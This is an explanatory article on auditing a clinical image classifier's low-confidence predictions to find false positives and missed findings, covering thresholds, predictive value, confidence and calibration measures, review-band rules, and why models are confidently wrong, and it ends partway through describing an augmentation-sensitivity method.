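# Using a clinical classifier's low-confidence predictions to find its false positives and missed findings

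## What a clinical classifier outputs and how it goes wrong

A clinical classifier is a program that sorts patients' scans or records by whether they show a particular condition. Hospitals use classifiers to look for bleeding in the brain on head scans, blood clots on chest scans, and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in electronic records. Most classifiers that read images are neural networks trained on thousands of past cases with known answers. All classifiers make mistakes, and a hospital seldom finds out promptly which predictions were wrong. One response is to audit the predictions with the lowest confidence by having a clinician or a second program re-examine them. The classifier being audited is the *primary model*, and any other program used to question, explain or replace its predictions is an *auxiliary model*.

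### Scores, thresholds and errors

The primary model gives each scan a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the scan more closely resembles the diseased cases in the training data. The developer then sets a *decision threshold*, and scans that score above it count as positive and the rest as negative. With a threshold of 0.5, scans that score 0.53 and 0.97 are both positive, though a slight change in the image might have made the first one negative.

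The distance between the score and the threshold is the *margin*, which is 0.03 for one scan and 0.47 for the other. It is the simplest measure of confidence, though not the only one. Auditors who use it choose a cut-off, say 0.2, and treat every scan with a smaller margin (a score between 0.3 and 0.7) as a *low-confidence case*.

A *false positive* is a case the model calls positive although the condition is absent, and a *missed finding* is a case it calls negative although the condition is present. To count either, someone has to decide whether the condition was present, and that judgement is the *reference standard*. When the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared a stroke tool in May 2026, the reference standard in a supporting test was a majority vote among expert radiologists (FDA, 2026).

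Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. A stricter threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Aidoc reported results to the FDA at several thresholds for its software that flags suspected brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on CT scans. The test set held 544 scans, 246 of them with an aneurysm. At the default threshold, sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 91.6%, or 30 missed aneurysms and 25 false positives. At the strictest threshold, the same model, without retraining, had a sensitivity of 86.2% and a specificity of 93.6%, or 34 missed aneurysms and 19 false positives.

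### An invented cohort of 10,000 scans

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital runs a primary model on 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show the disease, a *prevalence* of 10%. The model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 900 of the 1,000 diseased patients and misses 100. Its specificity is 94%, so it calls 8,460 of the 9,000 healthy patients negative and 540 positive.

A doctor who receives a positive call wants to know how likely it is to be right. The *positive predictive value* answers that: true positives divided by all positive calls, or 900 / (900 + 540) = 62.5%. More than a third of the alerts are wrong, even though the model is right about 94% of healthy patients, because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nine to one. In general:

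positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If only 1% of patients had the disease, the same model would produce 90 true positives and 594 false positives in 10,000 scans, and its positive predictive value would drop to 13%.

This is why test-set results can make a product look better than it is in practice. Nearly half the scans in Aidoc's aneurysm test were positive, so about 90% of the positive calls there were right. The same FDA document gives a positive predictive value of 47.6%, which fits a prevalence of about 8%. For the stroke tool of May 2026, which looks for blocked arteries, the FDA document gives a positive predictive value of 38.4%, which fits a prevalence of about 10%, the same as in the invented cohort. Roughly six in ten of the tool's alerts would be false, so the invented model is, if anything,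 fairly good by comparison.

Its 10,000 scans fall into four groups once the margin comes into play.

| Group | Scans | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident positives | 940 | 700 | 240 false positives | 26% |
| Uncertain positives | 500 | 200 | 300 false positives | 60% |
| Uncertain negatives | 300 | 250 | 50 missed findings | 17% |
| Confident negatives | 8,260 | 8,210 | 50 missed findings | 0.6% |

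An audit of low-confidence predictions covers the uncertain positives, to find false positives, and the uncertain negatives, to find missed findings. These two groups make up 8% of the scans and contain 350 of the 640 errors. The *number needed to review*, which is the number of flagged cases someone must re-examine to find one error, is 1.7 for the uncertain positives and 6 for the uncertain negatives. It would be 165 for the confident negatives, which contain half of all the missed findings but which the audit does not cover.

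The share of scans with disease falls steadily down the table, from 74% to 40% to 17% to 0.6%, as it should if the score is informative. Most of the uncertain positives are still wrong because a developer who wants to catch 90% of the cases of a rare disease has to set the threshold low, at scores where healthy scans outnumber diseased ones. The model therefore labels many scans positive that are more likely healthy than not. This is deliberate, because a missed bleed usually does more harm than a needless second look.

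### Tools that show only a yes or no

A hospital can sort its scans this way only if it can see the scores, and many commercial products don't show them, partly for regulatory reasons. Many of the image-reading products on the US market are triage tools, meant to bring urgent scans to a radiologist's attention sooner. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines such a tool as one that "does not provide information from the image analysis other than triage and notification". Federal rules in the eCFR put software that also describes the location and character of a finding in a separate class. Its makers must show that clinicians detect or diagnose better with the software than without it. A company can avoid this harder test by selling a tool that only sends alerts, for which it must show effective triage, such as a shorter wait before someone opens an urgent scan.

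The radiologist gets little information from the classifier. When the stroke tool in the 2026 FDA document flags a suspected case, it shows a pop-up and a compressed grey preview image that doesn't mark where the problem might be. A negative result triggers no alert, so the tool responds the same way to a missed finding as to a healthy patient. A radiologist still reads the scan in the ordinary queue.

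Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that tools should report a confidence estimate with each answer. Kottler thinks no radiologist can be expected to know the quirks of several AI systems, such as a high error rate on images of patients who moved during the scan. Until vendors supply these estimates, a hospital that wants to audit low-confidence cases has to get the scores through an agreement with the vendor or estimate confidence with a separate model.

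### A brain-bleed detector in daily use

*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) reports how one commercial detector performed over a year of routine work. The conference abstract, by researchers at Emory University and their colleagues, preceded a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. The team started with 52,719 head CT scans that the detector had processed, too many to relabel by hand. Three trainee radiologists annotated 500 of them, and senior radiologists adjudicated 100 of those. The team used these cases to tune and test a prompt for the language model GPT-4o, which then extracted the labels from the remaining radiology reports. After the team removed uncertain cases and bleeds that followed surgery, 48,208 scans remained, 3,136 of them with a bleed.

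The detector's sensitivity was 81.5%, down from 93.6% at regulatory clearance, while its specificity was 97.4%, up from 92.3%. Chavoshi and colleagues' conclusion that the detector did worse than at clearance therefore holds only for sensitivity. The detector missed about 580 bleeds and raised about 1,170 false positives. At the clearance rates, it would have missed about 200 bleeds and raised about 3,470 false positives on the same scans. So it made fewer errors in total, but nearly three times as many of the dangerous errors, missed bleeds. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, and a different mix of patients might too.

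The abstract names no product, but its two clearance figures match those of an Aidoc brain-bleed tool that the FDA cleared in 2018. That tool's clearance test used only 198 scans, according to the copy of the FDA summary at Innolitics, a medical-software firm. If the two products are the same, sampling error alone is a poor explanation for the gap, because both everyday figures fall outside the test's 95% confidence intervals (86.6% to 97.6% for sensitivity and 85.4% to 96.6% for specificity). The company's performance goal was to exceed 80% on each measure, which a sensitivity of 81.5% would still have met.

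The detector missed some kinds of bleed more often than others. Its sensitivity varied most with size, from 95.9% for bleeds larger than 10 millimetres to 75.2% for small ones. Age mattered nearly as much, with a sensitivity of 86.8% for acute bleeds, 69.2% for subacute ones and 66.8% for chronic ones. The detector found 77.8% of bleeds confined to one compartment of the head and 93.6% of those that had spread across several. It found 96.0% of bleeds in the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers inside the brain, but 78% of those in the tissue of the occipital lobe at the back. Outside the brain tissue, it found 77% of bleeds that lay only along the outer curve of the brain and 93% of those that also reached the folds of membrane between its parts.

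These rates are only as reliable as their reference standard, which is a radiologist's report as read by GPT-4o. In the team's tests, GPT-4o had a specificity of 97% across bleeds and their subtypes, but negative scans outnumbered positive ones by 14 to 1, so even a small error rate could matter. If GPT-4o had wrongly read a bleed into 0.5% of the negative reports, about 225 of the 3,136 scans labeled as bleeds would have been healthy. Nearly all of those would have counted as misses by the detector, and its sensitivity on the real bleeds would have been about 88%. The measured sensitivity could also be too high, because a bleed that both the radiologist and the detector missed would count as a correct negative. Sensitivity probably falls too steeply from large to small bleeds for label errors to explain all of the drop, but the exact shortfall against clearance is less certain than one would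 expect from the number of scans.

An evaluation like this also comes too late to help the patients it includes. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiology tools commonly go unmonitored after deployment. When hospitals do check them, they do so retrospectively, usually on a small subset of scans, because radiologists have to label the scans by hand.

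In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket review. The petitioner had asserted that radiologists readily notice changes that affect a tool's safety. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that the patient's true condition may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. It noted that a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false positive on a screening mammogram without a biopsy.

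### Flagging, explaining and correcting

An audit of low-confidence cases can pursue three aims, and success at one of them does not guarantee success at another.

*Flagging*, or error detection, means ranking or marking individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, without knowing the true answer. If the invented hospital flags all 800 of its low-confidence cases, it marks 350 errors and 450 correct predictions. The flags on correct predictions are called *unnecessary flags*. No patient is better off yet, because all 540 false positives and 100 missed findings remain. The hospital only has a shorter list in which to look for some of them.

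*Explaining* an error means giving a reason for it. For example, a detector may mistake a calcium deposit for a bleed because calcium can look as bright as fresh blood on a CT scan. This explanation can help a developer retrain the model or help a hospital decide which patients to use it on, but it doesn't correct the model's answer on that scan. It can also do harm when the scan does show a bleed, because a convincing explanation about calcium may lead a reader to dismiss it.

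*Correcting* means replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and an audit that attempts this can do harm. Suppose the hospital reverses every uncertain positive because 60% of them are wrong. False positives fall from 540 to 240, but the 200 true positives in that group become missed findings, which rise from 100 to 300. Total errors drop from 640 to 540, even though three times as many sick patients now have a negative result. Any claim that a method corrects errors should therefore include the number of false positives and the number of missed findings, before and after.

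Instead of reversing the model's answer on a doubtful case, the hospital can withhold it and leave the decision to a clinician, which is called *deferral*. A clinician who read all 500 uncertain positives without a mistake would remove 300 false positives and add no missed findings. But clinicians make mistakes, and the scans that get low-confidence predictions may well be hard for them too.

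## How confidence is measured and the uncertain cases chosen

To audit low-confidence cases, a hospital needs to give each prediction a score that tends to be lower when the prediction is wrong. The margin is one such score. Researchers have proposed many others, which differ in how much access to the primary model and how much computation they need.

### Measures based on the model's scores

Most neural networks that classify images produce raw outputs called *logits*, then use a function called *softmax* to convert them into probabilities that add up to 1. The *maximum class probability* is the largest of these. For a single condition with score p, it is the larger of p and 1 − p, so scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both give a confidence of 0.9.

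The margin is |p − t|, where p is the classifier's score and t is the decision threshold. The margin and the maximum class probability rank cases in the same order if t is 0.5, but can disagree at other thresholds. Suppose t is 0.2 and two scans score 0.22 and 0.6. The margin puts the first scan ahead for review (0.02 against 0.4), while the maximum class probability puts the second ahead (0.6 against 0.78). *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) used the probability of whichever class the model predicted. In this example, that gives 0.22 for the borderline positive but 0.82 for a borderline negative that scores 0.18, so borderline positives go to review well ahead of borderline negatives.

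*Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With only two classes, it ranks cases by uncertainty in the same order as the maximum class probability, so it can add information only when the model chooses among three or more classes, such as types of bleed. Even then, the difference may be negligible. In a test on photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between the two measures rounded to 1.000 (Gogulapati, 2026, *ShiftGuard*).

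### Measures that need more runs or more access

An auditor can also run the model on slightly altered copies of a scan, a method called *test-time augmentation*. One measure of confidence is the share of copies that get the same answer as the original. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, added noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Another measure is the maximum class probability after averaging the scores over the copies.

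*Dropout sampling* alters the network instead of the image. Many developers train networks with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. If dropout stays on after training, repeated runs on the same scan give different scores, which the auditor averages. An *ensemble* averages the scores of several separately trained networks. An average doesn't show whether the networks disagree. Two networks that both score a scan 0.5 have the same average as two that score it 0.05 and 0.95. An auditor can measure the disagreement by subtracting the networks' mean entropy from the entropy of their average score. The result is zero for the first pair and large for the second.

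Distance measures compare a scan with training scans using *features*, the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. TrustScore, one of the measures Bernhardt and colleagues tested, divides the scan's distance to the nearest training case of any other class by its distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class. A value below 1 means the scan is closer to a case from another class.

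*Conformal prediction* gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The hospital takes n past cases with known answers and, for each, subtracts the probability the model gave to the true answer from 1. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and picks the value at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, where β is the error rate it will tolerate. With 99 past cases and β = 10%, that is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, every answer with a probability of at least 0.3 goes into the set, so scans that score between 0.3 and 0.7 get both answers. For a yes-or-no condition, conformal prediction chooses a cut-off but doesn't change how scans rank by confidence.

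The set will contain the true answer for at least 90% of new cases on average, provided they come from the same source as the past ones. But this average can hide missed findings. If 10% of patients have the disease, sets that ruled it out for every patient would also be right 90% of the time. A hospital can guard against this by running the procedure separately for diseased and healthy patients.

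| Measure | What the auditor needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability, margin, entropy | Scores | None |
| Agreement across altered copies | Yes-or-no answers on altered scans | One run per copy |
| Average score across altered copies | Scores on altered scans | One run per copy |
| Dropout sampling | The network itself, with dropout layers | Often about ten runs |
| Ensemble | Training data and code | Several trainings, one run per network |
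| Distance from training cases | Internal features and reference cases | A search through those cases |
| Conformal sets | Scores and labeled local cases | Labeling |

When the vendor shows only a yes or no, the hospital can use only one measure in the table, agreement across altered copies, and only if it can submit altered scans. If it can't submit them, it has to compare the product's answers with those of its own auxiliary models. Saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most influenced a prediction, are another proposed signal, but most methods of drawing them need access to the network.

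### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right: of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

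Good calibration doesn't make errors easier to find. Bernhardt and colleagues showed this by simulating two models that make identical predictions. The first has perfectly calibrated confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The second compresses the same values into the range 0.9 to 1, which keeps their order but makes nearly all of them far too high. The calibration error was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but confidence separated right from wrong predictions equally well in both.

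The most common repair, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by a constant T. Values of T above 1 pull scores toward 0.5, and values below 1 push them toward 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the least confident scan is still the least confident afterward. (With another threshold, the order on each side of it stays the same, but a case just above may change places with one just below.)

Rescaling does matter if the hospital keeps a fixed cut-off. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to find collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays from one hospital system. They fitted the temperature T on 202 scans from that system, then applied the networks to another hospital's scans. Every fitted temperature was below 1. The calibration error hardly changed, but average confidence on wrong predictions rose for both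 networks on both conditions, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764.

Zhang and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, which it would be for a clinician who reads the score as a probability. A hospital that always reviews its 100 least confident scans would be unaffected, because it would review the same 100 with or without temperature scaling. But at a temperature of 0.746, which the team fitted for one network, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.76. An audit that still reviewed only scores from 0.3 to 0.7 would then skip scans that it used to review.

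### Scoring a confidence measure

*Error-detection AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5, and 1 means that every wrong prediction has lower confidence than every correct one. For example, if ten predictions are numbered from least to most confident and numbers 1, 3 and 8 are wrong, there are 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 15 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

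A *risk–coverage curve* plots how the error rate among the remaining predictions changes as the auditor sets aside more of the least confident ones. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that remain.

| Set aside | Coverage | Errors remaining | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 3 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
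| 8 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The error rate rises from 14% to 20% because predictions 4 and 5 were correct, so setting them aside shrinks the group without removing the remaining error. The curve's average height over all ten steps, the *AURC*, is about 19%; a lower value is better.

The curve of error rate against coverage, the share of cases kept, is smoother with more cases. Gogulapati's network misclassified 708 of 10,000 photographs. Setting aside the 10% of photographs with the highest entropy removed 427 of those errors and lowered the error rate from 7.1% to 3.1%. The rate was 1.2% at 80% coverage and 0.16% at 50%, or 8 errors in 5,000 photographs.

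AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors the model makes, while AURC falls if the model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that an ensemble can therefore look better on a risk–coverage curve only because it is more accurate.

### Whether elaborate measures beat plain confidence

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six kinds of medical image, from chest X-rays to microscope images of kidney cells. They kept the network and its training the same wherever they could, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. No method consistently beat plain softmax confidence, not even those that needed several networks or repeated runs. The scores were useful, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but even with unnecessary flags on 20% of the correct predictions,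 a very high share of errors went unflagged on most datasets. In the invented cohort of 10,000 scans, that rate would mean almost 1,900 unnecessary flags.

Those tests used images much like the training images. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added blurred and noisy images, new hospitals and unfamiliar forms of disease. They concluded that no published method beat plain confidence across all these conditions, in line with an earlier benchmark on non-medical images, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). Dropout sampling did slightly better than plain confidence in their results, with a lower AURC in 8 of 13 settings, the same in 4 and a higher one in 1. The gains were small, such as a fall from 23.1% to 22.1% on chest X-rays from a new hospital, and some may reflect better accuracy.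 Bungert and colleagues judged none of the systems reliable enough for clinical use.

Kalita and Singh went further and worked out why agreement across altered copies adds so little. They proved that a change to an image can flip the answer only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where γ is the gap between the two largest logits and ‖Δ‖ is how far the change moves the logits. Answers that flip therefore tend to be those with a small gap, which the margin has already ranked as doubtful. Agreement could still help if wrong predictions moved further than correct ones with the same gap. They didn't: among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.515.

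The exceptions were small photographs to which Kalita and Singh added heavy noise. On these, a score that combined agreement with the change in confidence beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. An auditor could hardly have used this without labeled examples of similar noise. When training covered every kind of corruption except noise, adding these signals to plain confidence improved the AUROC on noisy images by only 0.002.

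Evidence from medical images is more mixed. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on ultrasound images of ovarian tumors. Plain confidence had the lowest error-detection AUROC at hospitals that had contributed training data, but at two new hospitals it did better than dropout sampling and ensembles. The test at the contributing hospitals included 278 patients, so small differences there mean little.

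| Test | Plain confidence (AUROC) | Alternative (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Kalita and Singh, four image sets | 0.876 | Agreement across copies, 0.700 |
| Kalita and Singh, retinal scans only | 0.778 | Agreement across copies, 0.616 |
| Kalita and Singh, small photographs | 0.920 | Average score across copies, 0.939 |
| Gogulapati, small photographs | 0.923 | Distance, 0.822 |
| Gogulapati, small photographs | 0.923 | Distance with confidence and entropy, 0.881 |
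| Konuk and colleagues, familiar hospitals | 0.727 | Dropout sampling, 0.771 |
| Konuk and colleagues, new hospitals | 0.760 | Dropout sampling, 0.719 |

Gogulapati's result comes from one training run and a deliberately simple distance measure, so it doesn't rule out better distance measures. Still, adding distance to confidence and entropy made the ranking worse, so an extra signal can do harm. In the retinal study, the only measure that hospitals with yes-or-no products could use was barely better than chance.

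Retraining the model may achieve more. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' outcomes from clinical notes. They penalized confident mistakes during training and pulled each patient's predicted risk toward the outcomes of similar patients. For death within 30 days, the AURC fell from 0.024 to 0.009, while an ensemble reached only 0.020 and dropout sampling stayed at 0.024. Some of that drop could come from fewer errors instead of a better ranking. A hospital can't retrain a vendor's product, though. If it has only the scores, plain confidence is still the sensible default, and averaging over a few altered copies is worth testing locally.

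### A brain-bleed detector's own confidence score

Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a confidence score as a clinical cut-off. They ran a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 head CT scans from a German university hospital, 314 of them with a bleed. The related commercial product displays only "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". The prototype adds a score from 50% to 100%, which combines how close the prediction is to the decision threshold with a separate estimate of the network's uncertainty.

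On its own, the prototype missed 20 bleeds and produced 101 false positives. The team tested confidence cut-offs from 55% to 100%, chose 60%, and counted every scan below it as positive. This sent 73 more scans (2.5%) to a radiologist and reduced the number of missed bleeds to 16.

The reported gains are inconsistent. Each recovered miss should add exactly one true positive, but the text gives 3 fewer misses and 7 more true positives. Comparing the final counts with the paper's table gives 4 fewer misses and 5 more true positives. If four misses were recovered, a radiologist would have to re-read about 18 scans to find one missed bleed. That may be worthwhile for a dangerous condition, but the other 16 missed bleeds lay outside the band.

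The cut-off only turned negatives into positives, so it could not reduce false positives. If nobody re-read the 73 scans, about 69 of them would become false positives, and the positive predictive value would fall from 74% to about 64%.

Tombach and colleagues justify the 60% cut-off with a rise in the area under the ROC curve from 0.797 to 0.865. This area is the probability that the detector ranks a scan with a bleed above one without. A detector with the prototype's sensitivity and specificity must have an area of at least 0.90, so the 0.797 can't be a measure of how well the prototype finds bleeds, and it is unclear what it does measure. The team also chose the cut-off on the same scans it used to report the benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

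### How wide to make the uncertain band

The simplest way to set the band is by review capacity. A hospital that handles 1,000 scans a week and can re-read 50 of them would set its cut-off at the 5th percentile of recent confidence values. This method requires no labels, but it gives no information about the errors that remain.

With labeled cases, the hospital can instead set a limit on the error rate outside the band. Gogulapati tried a series of cut-offs on labeled images, calculated a conservative upper bound on the error rate for each, and chose the cut-off that accepted the most predictions with a bound below 5%. With 1,000 labeled images, this rule accepted 85% of new predictions, of which 2.1% were wrong. With 250, the bounds were looser and the rule accepted 71%. A single limit on all errors is risky when disease is rare, because the accepted predictions can meet the limit and still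 include most of the missed findings.

Neither method takes account of the harm that each kind of error does. A rule that does so goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Let p be the probability of disease, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false positive and R the cost of a review, and assume that the reviewer is always right. Calling the case negative costs p × M on average, and calling it positive costs (1 − p) × F. The hospital picks the cheapest option:

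- leave the case negative if p < R / M
- leave it positive if p > 1 − R / F
- review everything in between

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 30, a false positive 10 and a review 3, in arbitrary units. The hospital then reviews cases with a probability of disease between 0.1 and 0.7. Without review, the best threshold for calling a case positive would be 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. The review band extends 0.15 below that threshold and 0.45 above it, so using the same margin on both sides would be wrong.

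In the invented cohort, these costs select the same 800 scans as before, made up of the uncertain positives (40% with the disease) and the uncertain negatives (17%). If a review cost only 2, the upper limit would rise to 0.8 and the 940 confident positives would need review too, because 26% of them are wrong. If a miss cost 600 and a review 3, the lower limit would drop to 0.005. The confident negatives, with a disease rate of 0.6%, would then need review, and the audit would cover nearly every scan.

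Error costs also determine which cases to review first when staff are short. If a false positive costs 10 and a miss costs 30, re-reading an uncertain positive saves 6 on average (60% of 10), and re-reading an uncertain negative saves about 5 (17% of 30). If a miss cost 100 instead, re-reading an uncertain negative would save about 17, so uncertain negatives should go first even though only about one in six is wrong.

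Chow's rule needs real probabilities, so it requires good calibration, unlike ranking. If a model reports a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 12%, they will be left out of a band that starts at 10%. The rule also has to allow for reviewers' mistakes. Konuk and colleagues found that doctors, too, made more errors on the cases where the model was least certain, and that past a certain point, sending them more cases made the combined results worse. That point depended on the confidence measure. At familiar hospitals, the best results came from referring 5% of cases with one measure and 40% with another. Konuk and colleagues also caution that a cut-off chosen at one group of hospitals may not suit a new group, which would have to collect its own labeled cases to set a cut-off.

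## Errors made with high confidence and how an audit can find them

An audit of low-confidence cases can't find errors outside the band it covers or estimate how many there are. A real hospital wouldn't know the counts, but in the invented cohort these errors make up 290 of the 640. They are 240 false positives and 50 missed findings that the primary model scored far from the threshold.

### Where most errors lie and where the error rate is highest

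In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of brain tumor, gliomas and meningiomas, on MRI scans. Gliomas invade the surrounding brain and need urgent treatment, while meningiomas usually form a distinct mass that doctors manage less aggressively. The network misclassified 19 of 450 test patients, and 15 of those errors had a confidence above 0.9. None of its predictions had a confidence below 0.7, so a hospital that reviewed only predictions below that threshold would have had nothing to review.

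| Confidence | Predictions | Wrong | Accuracy | Reviews per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 435 | 15 | 96.6% | 29 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 4 | 73% | about 4 |

Most of the errors have confidence above 0.9 because 97% of the predictions do. The error rate is nearly eight times as high in the lower band, although with only 15 cases the true rate there could be from about 11% to 52%. A hospital with time to re-read 15 scans should still choose those 15, but it would miss 79% of the errors.

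The network's confident mistakes are consistent with its good calibration (calibration error 0.0165). A calibrated model that makes 435 predictions with an average confidence of 96.6% should get about 15 of them wrong.

High confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct prediction in a study of intensive-care alarms. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained a model to judge whether an alarm was genuine from the last 60 seconds of a patient's heart, oxygen and breathing signals. It misjudged 117 of 498 alarms, dismissing 65 true ones and accepting 52 false ones. Its confidence was above 80% for 85 of the 117 errors. Ramachandran doesn't report how many of the 381 correct predictions were also above 80%, but even if all of them were, 18% of the confident predictions (85 of 466) were wrong.

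An audit with a high yield can still miss most errors. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports a test on chest X-rays in which the 1,091 most uncertain images, 4.3% of the test set, contained 640 errors, or one for every 1.7 images reviewed. The other 5,759 errors, 90% of the total, were among the images that the method didn't refer for review.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A *shortcut* is a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many training X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that relies on drains may confidently flag patients who have already been treated and miss those who haven't. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces shortcuts to imaging protocols, scanner artifacts, unbalanced patient groups and hospital routines.

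One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested focused on the upper right lung when detecting collapsed lungs. They link this to where medical procedures had caused the condition in the training hospital's patients, a pattern that didn't hold at the second hospital. Pagonis and colleagues couldn't rule out that the brain-tumor network also used a shortcut, the brightness of healthy tissue. Its gliomas and meningiomas came from separate datasets, and on one type of MRI image this brightness differed between the datasets by more than a standard deviation.

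A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar scans. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that a network's features can change in many ways that barely affect its confidence. A scan can therefore be unlike anything in the training data and still score 0.99. Besides confidence, their detector checks how typical those neglected features are for the predicted class. It matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on non-medical images, a better record than the methods in the previous section. Its value on scans is unknown.

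A model trained on adults has not learned from examples of children. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, cites a 2022 warning from the College's American counterpart about an AI tool that failed to detect a brain bleed in a child.

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to tell a real event from a false alarm. A flat line on a heart monitor can mean that the patient's heart has stopped or that a sensor is disconnected. Only 12 of the 85 cardiac-arrest alarms in Ramachandran's data were genuine, so a model that dismisses such alarms is usually right. However, the classifier also dismissed one genuine arrest, with 99.35% confidence.

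Rare conditions are a problem even for a model that is well calibrated overall. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. Withholding the uncertain predictions, which should have improved results on the rest, instead lowered their main model's AUROC for disease from 0.739 to an average of 0.705 across cut-offs. They attribute the drop to poor calibration, because the calibration error was about 2% overall but 49% among patients who had the condition.

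The 49% is less serious than it looks. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 7% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is 93 percentage points too low for every patient who has the condition. An audit that selects cases by entropy would still leave these patients out of the review band, because a score of 0.07 counts as a confident negative. If the decision threshold is low, selecting cases by their distance from it would include some of these patients.

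Wrong labels can teach a network to make confident mistakes, and can also make a correct answer look like a confident mistake. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports wrong patient ages, unreliable drain annotations and a greyed-out image in public chest X-ray collections.

Ambiguous labels seem to explain low-confidence predictions better than they explain confident errors. In *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline*, Pastori, Fati and colleagues (2026) defined a response to chemotherapy as a reduction in tumor burden of at least 30%. Many of their model's correct but uncertain predictions were for patients close to that cut-off. Closeness to the cut-off didn't explain the confident errors, so the team recommended a targeted review to look for systematic causes. The test set had only 54 patients.

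Finally, a threshold set at one hospital may not suit another. Suppose diseased patients score around 0.6 at the hospital where the developer set a threshold of 0.5, but around 0.2 at a hospital with different scanners, where healthy patients score 0.05. At the second hospital, the model still ranks patients correctly, but it calls nearly all of them negative, and a review band from 0.3 to 0.7 contains almost nobody. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% when it was moved between hospitals with its thresholds unchanged.

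Scores can shift upward too. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI tool's recall rate, to nearly 50% of studies. A new threshold brought the rate back to an acceptable level.

### Looking for unstable images

Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for error-prone chest X-rays without using the primary model's score. They rotated each image by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. They then ran the original and the four copies through RAD-DINO, a separate network that turns a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. The risk score is the total distance that the numbers move:

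s(x) = Σ ‖f(rotated x) − f(x)‖

where f(x) is the list of 768 numbers for image x. The method needs no labels. Shu and colleagues used it to sort 42,918 test images into four groups, from most to least stable, and compared three classifiers on four conditions.

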